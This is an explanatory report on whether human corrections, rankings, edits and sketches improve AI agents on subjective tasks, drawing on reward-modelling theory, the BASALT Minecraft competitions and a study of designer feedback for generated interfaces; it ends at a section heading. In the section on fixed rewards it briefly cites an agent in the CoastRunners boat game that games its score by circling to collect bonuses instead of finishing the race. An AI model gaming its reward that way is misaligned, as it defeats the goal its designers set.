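# Whether human corrections and guidance improve AI agents on subjective or ambiguous tasks

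## Correction and fixed reward when no answer is clearly right

AI agents are systems, today mostly built on large language models, that work towards a goal in several steps. They search, use tools, write files and continue based on what they find. Many of the tasks people give them have no answer that a rule could check. For example, the owner of an online outdoor shop might ask an agent to write a product page for a new rain jacket. A program can check that the price matches the catalogue and that the links work, but not whether the page is good, and the owner may well send the draft back with comments. Researchers have tested whether such comments improve an agent's work, and whether a scoring rule fixed in advance would do as well, in settings from video games to paid freelance work.

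### Subjective and ambiguous tasks

The draft can disappoint for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The request may have been ambiguous. For example, the owner may have wanted a page for wholesale buyers but not mentioned it, and one more sentence from the owner would settle the question. Or part of the task may be subjective, meaning that competent people can disagree about which version is better even when they know all the relevant facts. Two experienced copywriters who know everything the owner wants may still disagree about whether the page should open with a joke.

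*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) formally defines a query as ambiguous if more than one valid solution fits it. A set of user preferences resolves the ambiguity when exactly one solution fits both the query and the preferences. In the paper's example, "seniority" could mean age, rank or joining date. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) counts a request as underspecified only when its words and the available context together fail to determine what the agent should do. By this definition, the jacket request may be quite clear to an agent that has seen the shop's forty other pages.

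*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts the information that can be missing from workplace tasks into goals, constraints, inputs and context. For the jacket, these might be the intended reader, the permitted length, the right folder of photographs and the colleague who has to approve the text. The paper also separates requests that have several complete readings from requests that nobody can carry out without the missing information. An answer from the requester resolves either kind, and "ambiguous" here covers both.

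Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several annotators compared the same pairs of chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read small samples of these disagreements by hand and traced 20% and 22% of them to prompts with more than one valid reading. Differences in length contributed to 38% and 44%, and aesthetic taste to 14% and 22%; a disagreement could have several causes. Clearer prompts might therefore have prevented about a fifth of the disagreements.

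The annotators in those datasets were judging answers to other people's prompts, though. The person who wrote the prompt could have told them how long an answer she wanted. Corrections can help most when one client's taste decides, because answering a subjective question then partly means finding out what that client likes.

### Fixed rewards

A fixed reward is a scoring rule that someone sets before training or before the task and that does not change in response to what the agent does. For the jacket page, the score could be a count of required items, another model's mark against a written rubric, or a prediction of how many visitors will buy. In training, the agent produces many pages, the rule scores each one, and an optimisation method adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring pages more likely. The rule can also steer an agent without training. For example, the agent can write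 ten drafts and submit the highest-scoring one.

A fixed reward is consistent and takes little effort to apply, but a rule written in advance covers only what its designers foresaw. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, write that a reward function is treated as the single source of truth about the best behaviour in every situation, when it is only one piece of evidence about what the designers want. They describe an agent trained on the score of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which learned to circle forever collecting bonus items and never finished the race. The race had a clear goal, but for work that people judge by aesthetic criteria, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a true reward function might not exist, in which case a fixed rule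 would have nothing to approximate.

### Forms and timing of human input

People can give an agent much more than a score. The forms differ in what the agent can learn from them.

| Input | On the jacket page | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | "6 out of 10" | How good the whole page is, but not where it falls short |
| Ranking | "Draft B over draft A" | Which draft is better, but not why |
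| Comment | "Too jokey for our customers" | The fault, and perhaps the direction of the remedy |
| Edit | The owner rewrites the first line | Where the fault lies and one acceptable replacement, seldom the reason |
| Takeover | The owner writes the sizing section herself | How she does that part of the job |
| Answer to a question | "It's for wholesale buyers" | The piece of information that the agent asked for |

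Comments, edits and takeovers are corrections when they respond to something the agent has done, while answers and prior instructions are guidance. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) say in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* that ratings and rankings are easy to collect in bulk but give a less specific signal, while edits give a clear one but take the user more effort.

When the input arrives matters as much as its form. Input during the task can still keep the page from going in the wrong direction, but it requires an interruption. Pu and colleagues identify three drawbacks of asking: the user has to switch attention, the work waits for a reply, and too many questions reduce the user's trust.

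Input between attempts comes after a finished draft and shapes the next one. It is the easiest kind of input to study because a judge can compare the two drafts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes a correction after the fact from an intervention while the agent is acting. After an intervention, researchers can only estimate what the agent would have done alone, so they can't know whether a takeover that rescued a page was necessary.

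In training, developers collect judgements from many people and use them to adjust the model before the shop owner uses it. These judgements often become part of a fixed reward, so a fixed reward can also reflect human judgement. Correction differs because someone can still judge the current page.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The usual way to turn human judgements into a reward begins with rankings of two outputs. Annotators see a prompt and two answers, and pick one. Developers then fit a reward model, a model that gives any new output a score, so that its scores reproduce the choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

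P(a preferred to b) = exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 0.5 gives 62%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting starts with more or less arbitrary scores and goes through the recorded choices. For each choice, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator picked. If the picked answer trailed by 0.5, that probability was 38% and the loss is high, so training raises the picked answer's score and lowers the other's.

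Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to every score changes none of them, so a score of 2.1 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons, not as a measuring device. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions, including that one number captures everything people care about and that it doesn't matter which annotator made the choice. Both assumptions are less likely to hold on subjective tasks.

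Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the annotator's choice but never reaches the reward model. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on the pooled reward therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly benefits most users but seriously harms those who need it.

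Each comparison also carries little information. A choice between two drafts gives at most one bit on average, and it reaches one bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If the agent could have predicted the choice nine times in ten, it gives less than half a bit. An edit also shows what to change. If the jacket page has twenty sentences and each was equally likely to be at fault, the location of the edit alone gives about 4.3 bits, not counting the new wording.

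Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) took a modest step in this direction in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*. People compared two simulated car journeys and also named which of seven features, such as speed or distance to other cars, mattered most to their choice. That extra answer provides at most 2.8 bits of information. The driving style learned from the richer answers suited participants better than the one learned from comparisons alone. But the reasons for an edit can be as unclear as the reasons for a ranking. For example, an owner who deletes a joke may dislike jokes in general or only that one.

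### A worked example: formal or casual

Suppose that 60% of an agent's clients want product pages in a formal tone and 40% want a casual one, and that each client knows which. Annotators drawn at random from these clients compare a formal page with a casual one, and the formal page wins 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model reproduces that figure when

r_formal − r_casual = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

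An agent that maximises this reward always writes formally, even if the formal page scores only slightly higher. It satisfies 60% of clients and never the other 40%.

Training in practice includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but this penalty preserves few casual pages. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved that the best policy under this penalty raises the population's preferences to the power 1/β, where β is the penalty's strength, usually between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, an 80/20 split of opinion becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%. If the starting model writes both tones equally often, the same formula turns the 60/40 split into roughly 98% against 2%.

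Tone is only one such choice. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes users who are in the minority on formality, level of detail and style at once. If clients split 60/40 on each of three independent choices, following the majority every time would fully suit only about 22% of them.

Suppose the agent instead writes a draft and then follows the client's correction. If the correction identifies the client's wish correctly 90% of the time, whichever tone that is, the agent satisfies 90% of clients, 30 percentage points more than if it always wrote formally. At 60% accuracy there is no gain. At 55% the correction still holds a little information about the client, but an agent that always obeys it does worse than one that ignores it and writes formally. The case for correction is strongest where clients differ most, because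 when they divide evenly, any correction that is right more than half the time helps. Where 90% want the same tone, a correction has to be right more than 90% of the time for the agent to do better by always following it.

A fixed reward can also reflect what a client wants if developers give the reward model the client's wish as an input, so that it scores casual pages higher for clients who want them. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) proposes roughly this, with the context either stated or inferred. The 30 points in the example come from knowing something about this client, and a correction is one way to learn it. A form that asks about tone might be another. Corrections keep an advantage when clients do not know what they want until they see a draft, or when the form leaves out the relevant question.

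The pooled figure of 0.41 also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of disagreement. Clients may fall into two settled camps, or each client may be undecided and pick the formal page six times in ten. In the second case, a correction reflects only what the client preferred at that moment, and the client may want the opposite on the next page. Real reward models can be even worse at representing disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on their two datasets and found that the gap between the two scores in a pair was about as large when annotators had split as when they had agreed.

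### What to ask of each experiment

An agent's second draft is often better than its first, but a comment given between the drafts may not be the cause. Isolating the comment's effect requires a comparison with an unguided retry, in which the agent revises its own draft without feedback.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, ran this control on 1,000 cases from real conversations with chatbots. When given the user's comment, the larger of their two models dealt with the complaint in 89% of cases and the smaller in 53%. Without it, the rates were 70% and 26%. For the larger model, most of the apparent benefit came from having a second try, but the comment added 19 points. These figures need some caution because a language model decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and on real conversations its verdicts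 agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers had also filtered out comments that applied to only one user, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan after the fact. This made sense for their purpose, but it removed the kind of correction that matters most on a subjective task.

Whether feedback appears to help can depend on who judges the result. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, and had a stronger language model choose the better of the two revisions. It chose the revision that solved the problem in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. For a product page, the client is the natural judge because the page is meant to meet her wishes. But she may approve of a revision because it contains her own suggestion, so her approval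 is weaker evidence that the page improved. An outside judge avoids this bias but has different tastes from the client.

What the human supplies also matters. "The jacket weighs 310 grams" is a fact, and "Drop the joke" is a judgement. "Try again" is neither, though it shows that the draft was unsatisfactory. In a separate test on answers with planted errors, mostly in code and mathematics, Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied how much detail the feedback gave. The smaller model repaired 49% of the answers with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when also told how to fix it. The largest gain, about 15 points, came from adding the remedy. On a product page, the catalogue could supply a factual remedy such as the jacket's weight, but the client would still have to judge the joke.

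## Minecraft tasks with no reward function

In 2021, a group of AI researchers set agents four tasks with the same difficulty as the invented jacket page example. The agents worked in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a landscape of blocks, collect materials and build whatever they like. The tasks formed the BASALT competition (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks), which ran at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. The organisers wanted to encourage methods that learn what to do from people instead of from a score.

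### The four tasks

In the first task, the agent has to find a natural cave within three minutes, without digging down to reach one. In the second, it starts in the mountains with a bucket of water and has to build a "beautiful waterfall", then end the game while looking at it from a good spot, which counts as taking a photograph. The third task is to build an animal pen beside a village house and get at least two animals of the same kind into it. The fourth is to build a new house in the style of the village, in a suitable place and without damaging anything.

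A program with access to the game's data could check some of this, such as how many animals are in the pen, but not whether a waterfall is beautiful. The instructions for the house ask for slight differences from the existing houses, so a program that measured similarity would give its highest score to an exact copy. People would seldom disagree about whether a player is standing in a cave, but "cave" is hard to define in code.

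The choice of game also mattered. Shah and colleagues, who proposed the competition, point out that many older video games reveal the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that doesn't play as intended dies or gets stuck, so even an agent that only seeks novelty tends to score well. In Minecraft, a player can do almost anything and keep playing.

### From recordings to a ranking

Each team received the task descriptions and a set of demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing the tasks, including every key press and mouse movement. It could build its agent by any method, including hand-written rules, as long as it took no hidden information from the game. The organisers then recorded the finished agents in test worlds. A judge read the task description, watched two agents attempt the same task in the same world, and chose the better one or declared a draw.

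The organisers turned thousands of these choices into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for players of competitive games. TrueSkill represents each agent's skill as a bell curve, with a mean μ for the best estimate and a standard deviation σ for the uncertainty. After each comparison, it raises the winner's mean and lowers the loser's. The change is larger when the result is surprising, or when the agent is new and its σ is still large. A draw pulls the two means together. Ignoring draws, the chance that agent A beats agent B is

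P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here β describes how much an agent's performance varies between attempts, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of zero into 50% and a large gap into nearly 100%. As with Bradley-Terry scores, only the differences between means matter.

The organisers then rescaled the means so that zero was the average of all players compared on that task that year, and averaged the four tasks. Scores from different years are therefore not comparable. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports the 2021 results, and *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2022 results. The table shows the top three teams from each year, the organisers' baselines, two 2022 teams that used human preferences,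 and the 2022 human and random players.

| Year | Entry | Method | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | KAIROS | Scripts, labelled images, imitation | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 |
| 2021 | obsidian | Imitation | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| 2021 | NotYourRL | Imitation | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| 2021 | Baseline | Imitation | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
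| 2022 | GoUp | Scripts, labelled images, imitation | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| 2022 | UniTeam | Copying from similar demonstrations | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 2022 | voggite | Imitation with hand-written triggers | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| 2022 | KAIROS | Imitation and human preferences | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| 2022 | KABasalt | Imitation and human preferences | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
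| 2022 | Baseline | Imitation | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| 2022 | Human player 1 | | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| 2022 | Human player 2 | | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| 2022 | Random actions | | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

### 2021: scripts and imitation

The organisers' baseline used behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, in which a model sees a frame from a demonstration and learns to predict which keys the human pressed next. In the waterfall task, the agent learned to walk towards existing waterfalls but rarely made one. Shah and colleagues write in their proposal that this was presumably because pouring water is a tiny fraction of the actions in the demonstrations.

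KAIROS, a team largely from the US Army Research Laboratory, avoided this problem by programming the rare actions by hand (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021, *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*). The team trained a classifier on 81,888 game images that people had labelled by content, such as caves, open ground or animals. A hand-written program used the classifier's output to select the agent's next step. The agent learned to walk around by imitation, but followed fixed sequences of actions to pour the water and build the pen and the house. Nearly all of the team's winning margin came from the waterfall task, and its average score on the other three tasks was about −0.05.

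The human labels contained hardly any judgement of quality. "Good waterfall view", for example, only meant that water was in sight. Goecks and colleagues tested how much the learned walking contributed by replacing it with random exploration. Seven people made 268 comparisons between the full agent, this scripted version, a purely imitating agent and recordings of human players. The mean TrueSkill ratings for doing the task best were 32.6 for the humans, 25.5 for the full agent, 24.2 for the scripted version and 20.3 for the imitating agent. If the team used the rating software's default settings, the full agent would beat the scripted one about 58% of the time and the imitating one about 79%, and would lose to a human about 87% of the time. The difference between the full and scripted versions is within the uncertainty of the ratings, so the scripts and the classifier seem to account for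 most of the full agent's performance.

On the waterfall task, the judges rated the full agent slightly above the humans, 26.5 to 24.4, but the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. The human recordings came from the demonstrations, not all of which completed the task. The judges also watched videos enlarged from 64 by 64 pixels, which can't have shown much of a waterfall's beauty.

Obsidian, which placed second, relied on imitation alone. Its method used the demonstrations to estimate how valuable each action is in each situation, and its network had a memory of earlier frames. This memory helped the agent stay near its new waterfall and end the game there instead of wandering off.

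NotYourRL, the third-place team, came closest to using the kind of reward model described in the previous section. It planned to have people compare short clips of play and to train a reward model on their choices, but it ran out of time and generated the choices by rule instead. The rules ranked human clips above agent clips, agent clips above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these choices with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training an agent with it produced no visible improvement, and the team submitted an agent trained by imitation alone. The high accuracy may have been of little use because a model can distinguish human play from clumsy play without learning what makes a good pen.

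The organisers allowed up to ten hours of live human feedback during training, but none of the top teams used any. Shah and colleagues warn that the three winners' scores were so close that repeating the judging might have changed their order.

### 2022: preferences get a trial

For the second competition, the organisers gave teams a better baseline, which adapted OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining) model to each task by imitation. VPT had already learned to move around and play Minecraft from recorded gameplay. Agents could now walk around competently, and the main differences were in placing blocks and acting coherently. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) attributes the baseline's trouble with longer plans to its short memory of past frames.

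GoUp, a team from the Chinese games company NetEase, won with much the same approach that KAIROS had used the year before. It labelled about 26,000 images of caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops, used VPT for walking, and wrote separate scripts for building pillars, walls and doors. It led every other team by a wide margin on the waterfall and house tasks. UniTeam searched the demonstrations for the moment most like the agent's current situation and copied what the human did next, searching again after at most 128 steps, or about six seconds. Voggite gave more weight to rare actions in training and added a few rules by hand, such as climbing down the mountain after pouring the water.

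Two teams did train on people's preferences. KAIROS returned with a new method in which people compared videos of the agent's own attempts. The team trained a reward model on their choices, and trained the agent on both that reward and the demonstrations. KABasalt also combined a reward model with imitation. Both teams finished slightly below the imitation baseline, averaging −0.36 and −0.38 against −0.32, although the competition's advisers gave both research prizes.

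These results are only weak evidence against learning from preferences. The differences from the baseline are small, and the leaderboard has no version of either agent without its preference data. KABasalt spent much of its effort making VPT work with existing reinforcement-learning software. A few hours of comparisons may also teach an agent little if it has never built a pen, because people can then only compare failed attempts.

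None of the six agents that finished in the top three of the 2021 and 2022 competitions learned from human reactions to its own behaviour. People judged the agents mainly to rank them. Shah and colleagues define feedback broadly, as any information about the designer's intent, and every leading team used feedback in that sense. Their definition includes demonstrations, but these show an agent what to do before it acts, so they are guidance. The programmers presumably watched their agents fail and rewrote the scripts, which would be a kind of correction, but the competitions didn't measure its effect.

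### The judges' reasons

The organisers later released the material from 2022 as a dataset. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports 13,928 videos of demonstrations, totalling 361 hours and 26 million pairs of images and actions. The dataset also contains 3,049 comparisons between 17 players: 13 teams, the baseline, a random agent and two of the organisers. The organisers recruited 65 judges on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had to pass a short test on Minecraft and justify each choice in writing. The judges' overall verdicts and their answers to more detailed questions give 27,905 points of comparison.

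Some of the questions concern facts, such as whether the player made a waterfall or harmed the village. Others require judging which waterfall was in the better location, which picture was better, which house looked more attractive or matched the village's style, and which player seemed more human. GoUp made waterfalls about as reliably as the human players, so a reward for making a waterfall would have scored them nearly the same, but the judges rated GoUp's locations and pictures much lower. Even a random agent that achieves nothing can do well on the question about harm.

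Judges declared a draw in 28% of comparisons for the cave, 31% for the waterfall and 44% for both the pen and the house. Milani and colleagues attribute the higher rates on the two building tasks to agents that were harder to tell apart. The rate was 80% in 2021, but the organisers recruited judges differently that year. Draw rates don't measure agreement, because two judges who both pick a winner may pick different ones. How often that happens would be a better measure of how subjective the tasks are.

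### The tasks in 2026

Agents have since improved at finding caves and making waterfalls, mostly by learning more from recordings of people. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Mirror, which combines two models. One is trained on videos of human play and generates a short video of what should happen next. The other predicts which keys and mouse movements would make it happen. The agent tries them, trains on what happens, and plans again from wherever it ends up. For BASALT, the researchers adapted the video model to the competition's demonstrations and let the agent practise for five hours of game time per task, with no reward and no human comments.

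Each attempt was scored pass or fail in 11 test worlds, so one success adds about nine percentage points. Mirror found a cave in 82% of attempts and made a waterfall in 36%. When the second model had also learned from recordings of human key presses, the rates rose to 91% and 45%, or one more world on each task. Human players succeeded in 95% of attempts at finding a cave and 100% at making a waterfall. Four other recent Minecraft models found caves in 36% to 45% of attempts and never made a waterfall.

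No learned agent in the comparison completed a pen or a house. GoUp's scripts from 2022 completed 18% of the pens and 91% of the houses. The comparison covers only agents built or trained for Minecraft, so it doesn't show how the general-purpose models of 2026 would do.

Pass rates also don't measure how well a task was done. GoUp passed the house task 91% of the time, close to the humans' 100%, but in 2022 the judges gave its houses a score of 1.11, against 2.28 and 2.34 for the two human players. The two measures use different scales, but the judges evidently saw a large difference between houses that would nearly all have passed.

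## Designers correcting generated user interfaces

The Minecraft competitions did not measure what a correction adds. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2026) at Apple compared several kinds of correction on a different subjective task, designing app screens. They asked 21 of the company's professional designers to rank, comment on, mark up or directly revise screens that a language model had generated. They then trained a separate model on each kind of feedback and had people compare the results.

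The study used the feedback to train reward models. It therefore shows which form of human judgement makes the best fixed reward, but not whether a designer's correction improves her own next draft.

### Generating the screens

The researchers had a language model write about 100,000 descriptions of screens. They gave about 200 of these to Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an openly available coding model, which produced 32 web pages for each description, or about 6,400 in all. An image generator supplied the pictures, and a browser turned each page into a screenshot.

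UIClip, a model that scores interface designs, then rated the screenshots. Its developers had trained it on web pages with artificially added design flaws. The researchers kept the 8 highest-scoring pages out of every 32, so that designers could give subtler feedback instead of pointing out obvious faults. The filter also made ranking harder, because the remaining pages were closer in quality.

### One screen, four kinds of feedback

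Wu and colleagues give the example of a checkout screen where the total cost is hard to find. Each form of feedback would differ in how it turns this screen into a training pair of one worse and one better design.

In the ranking condition, a designer sees the screen beside another page and picks the better one. If both are poor, she picks the better starting point for repairs. Her choice creates the preference pair, but both pages may hide the total.

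In the commenting condition, the designer types remarks about the screen, such as "poor information hierarchy", meaning that the layout doesn't show what matters most. Qwen2.5-Coder then uses her remarks to rewrite the page's code. The rewrite counts as the better design in a pair with the original.

In the sketching condition, the designer draws a box around the total and writes "make this text larger". A program finds the page element that overlaps most with the box, and Qwen2.5-Coder receives her remark and that element's code. In the revising condition, she opens an editable copy of the screen in a design program and moves or recolours the total herself. The screens before and after her changes form the pair.

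The procedure labelled every rewrite as the better design, even if the model had misunderstood the remark or damaged the layout.

Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each form of feedback, in random order. The table shows what they produced in that time, how often other people preferred the supposedly better design, and how well the trained models performed.

| Feedback | Examples | Average time each | Source of the better design | Agreement | Trained model against the original |
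|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 12 seconds | Generated page the designer chose | 49.2% | No gain |
| Comments | 152 | 1 min 27 s | Model's rewrite | 57.3% | No gain |
| Sketches | 181 | 1 min 13 s | Model's rewrite | 63.6% | Better, highest rated |
| Revisions | 64 | 3 min 27 s | Designer's own edit | 76.1% | Better |

Sketches took less time than comments because designers could point at an element instead of describing it. When sketching, designers made remarks that were about half as long, and they made more of them (2.7 per screen, compared with 1.9 for comments).

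### Agreement between expert judges

Six members of the research team, all experts in human-computer interaction, gave the 695 ratings behind the agreement figures. For each pair, they picked the design they thought was better, without knowing which was supposed to be better or which form of feedback had been used. If the ratings were spread evenly over the four forms of feedback, each percentage has a margin of error of about seven points. The lead of sketches over comments could then be due to chance, but the gap between revisions and rankings is too large for that.

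The percentages measure different things, though. For rankings, they measure how often a researcher and a designer chose the same page from a generated pair. For the other three forms, they measure how often a researcher preferred the edited page to the original. A designer who fixes an obvious fault can please people who don't share her taste. Even so, the researchers preferred the original to a professional's revision about a quarter of the time.

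*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) gives a better idea of how often people agree when they rank designs, because its dataset is larger. Twenty people judged the same 600 pairs of mobile screens generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two raters picked the same screen 62.4% of the time on average, which is only about a quarter of the way from chance (50%) to perfect agreement. Agreement was highest for forms, at 72%, and lowest for login, camera, media-player and terms-of-service screens, at 54% to 57%.

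These raters' level of expertise is unclear. *DesignPref* describes them as professional designers with at least a year's experience. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, reports identical agreement figures, apparently from the same data, but says the raters ranged from students who had taken an introductory design course to people with design-related jobs.

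### Training on the feedback

Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for each form of feedback. Each started from a version of UIClip that had not learned from human preferences. It took a screenshot and a description and produced a score s, and training reduced the loss

loss = max(0, m − (s_better − s_worse))

where m is a small margin, set at 0.01. The loss is zero once the better design leads by at least the margin. (The paper prints the two scores with opposite signs, which would favour the worse design, so this is presumably a misprint.) The researchers also mixed in pairs that UIClip had labelled, because designers had seen only the top 8 pages of each 32 and the reward model needed to recognise bad ones too.

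The code model then wrote 32 pages for each of about 11,600 descriptions, and the reward model scored them all. For each description, the researchers paired the highest-scoring page with another chosen at random. Training on these pairs with a method called ORPO made the code model more likely to write pages like the highest-scoring ones and less likely to write pages like the randomly chosen ones.

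The researchers gave 210 new descriptions to six versions of Qwen2.5-Coder: the original, one trained on UIClip's scores without designer feedback, and four trained on the different forms of feedback. Six members of the research team made 405 blind comparisons, or about 27 for each pair of models.

The model trained on sketches scored highest, slightly ahead of the one trained on revisions, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. Both did significantly better than the original model and the one trained on rankings. The models trained on comments and rankings scored slightly below the original, but not significantly so. Rankings came last, but the results give little reason to think that comments were better.

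UIClip's scores alone also improved the model, partly by teaching it to avoid obvious flaws such as overlapping text. The version trained on rankings started from the same point but finished last, so adding the designers' rankings seems to have cancelled that benefit.

### The comparison with GPT-5

The researchers then used the reward model trained on sketches to train two other code models, the small Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and the newer Qwen3-Coder 30B. Both improved significantly, and the judges significantly preferred designs from the trained Qwen3-Coder to those from GPT-5, OpenAI's much larger reasoning model.

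The 181 examples of expert feedback, which Wu and colleagues credit for this result, were not the only source of improvement. This second experiment had no version of Qwen3-Coder trained on UIClip's scores alone, so its results don't isolate the effect of the sketches. The starting model also mattered a great deal. Without any of this training, Qwen3-Coder significantly outperformed the older 32B model that had been trained on sketches.

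The task was also narrow. The models had to write a single page without JavaScript that resembled "an award-winning iOS app", and the judges saw only a screenshot. Qwen3-Coder had been trained on prompts in this format. The result is therefore weak evidence of which model would build the better working app.

### Why rankings did worse

Wu and colleagues argue that ranking often forces designers to choose between two flawed screens, while a revision shows how to fix the flaw. Designers with different tastes give opposite labels when they rank the same pair, but their revisions can differ without contradicting each other. For example, one designer might solve the checkout problem by colouring the total and another by moving it.

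The low agreement on rankings fits this account, but the code model trained only on pages it had written itself, scored by the reward model, and not on the designers' revisions. The revisions could therefore help only by training the reward model to give higher scores to the better pages among those the code model could already produce.

Training on comments produced no gain, even though a comment also addresses a screen's own faults and doesn't force a choice. Wu and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-Coder struggled to act on broad remarks such as "improve the information hierarchy", and that a stronger model might do better. They did not have the model retry without guidance, so some of the 57.3% agreement on comments may come from the rewriting alone, as much of the gain did in the chatbot experiment described earlier.

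Another possible explanation is that the designs in a revision pair differed more in quality. Peng and colleagues found that a rater's choice matched the majority's 78% of the time when she called one screen much better, and 67% when she called it only better. In Wu and colleagues' own check, the six researchers also ranked designs, picking the better of two screens, and they agreed with the intended choice on 76% of revision pairs. Ranking can therefore produce consistent answers when the two screens differ enough in quality. A cleaner experiment would have designers rank other designers' before-and-after screens, and compare a reward model trained on those rankings with one trained on the original labels.

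Designers spent the same total time on each form of feedback, so sketches were a better use of an hour than rankings. But a revision took about 17 times as long as a ranking, and designers might have ranked more reliably if they had taken longer. The raters in the larger dataset took 15 to 24 seconds per comparison, somewhat longer than Apple's designers, and still often disagreed.

Finally, all the designers worked for one company, and the judges came from the team that ran the study. A shared house style could raise agreement on revisions, because designers could add it themselves when revising a page but could only choose between generated pages when ranking. The choice of judges also put the ranking model at a disadvantage, because the research team's choices had matched the designers' rankings only about half the time. Even if the reward model had predicted those rankings perfectly,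 the judges might not have preferred the resulting pages. The designers might have judged the finished models differently.

### Rankings from one person

Rankings may work better when developers don't pool them across people with different tastes. In *DesignPref*, Peng and colleagues trained models to predict which screen a particular designer would choose. A model trained on that designer's own comparisons predicted her choices better than one trained on 20 times as many comparisons pooled across designers.

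Many of these differences in taste also seem fairly stable. Thirteen of the raters returned to explain their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. They kept their earlier choice 92.7% of the time, although they could see it when deciding. Some consistently put readability ahead of visual polish or preferred simple screens to more complete ones.

The 2026 study used such comparisons to choose screens for 12 new users. Each user first described in writing the interfaces they liked, then made eight choices between pairs of screens. The system treated the new user as a weighted mixture of the 20 earlier raters, each starting with a weight of 5%. After each choice, it multiplied every rater's weight by the probability that this rater would have made the same choice, then rescaled the weights to add up to 100%. For example, if ten raters each had an 80% probability of choosing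 the dark screen and the other ten each had a 20% probability, a user whose first choice was the dark screen would raise the first group's weights to 8% each and lower the second group's to 2% each. The system picked each new pair to learn as much as possible about which raters the user resembled.

For each of 20 new requests, a model generated 16 screens from the user's written description. The system then selected one by looking up how the earlier raters had judged similar pairs, giving more weight to raters who resembled the user. Users compared its selections with three alternatives.

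| How the system produced the screen | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Written description, then selection using the pairwise choices | 60.35% |
| Written description, then selection by a model that read the description | 50.9% |
| Written description, no further selection | 47.5% |
| No information about the user | 41.25% |

The first two methods selected from the same 16 screens, so the difference between their results came from how they selected. But the user's own eight choices may explain only a small part of that difference. In a separate test on the earlier raters, the system predicted a person's choices with 61.1% accuracy before that person had made any and 62.1% after eight, so most of its predictive ability came from the other raters' comparisons. The study with new users had no version that used only those comparisons, so it didn't measure how much the eight personal choices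 added.

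## Learning from users' edits and written corrections

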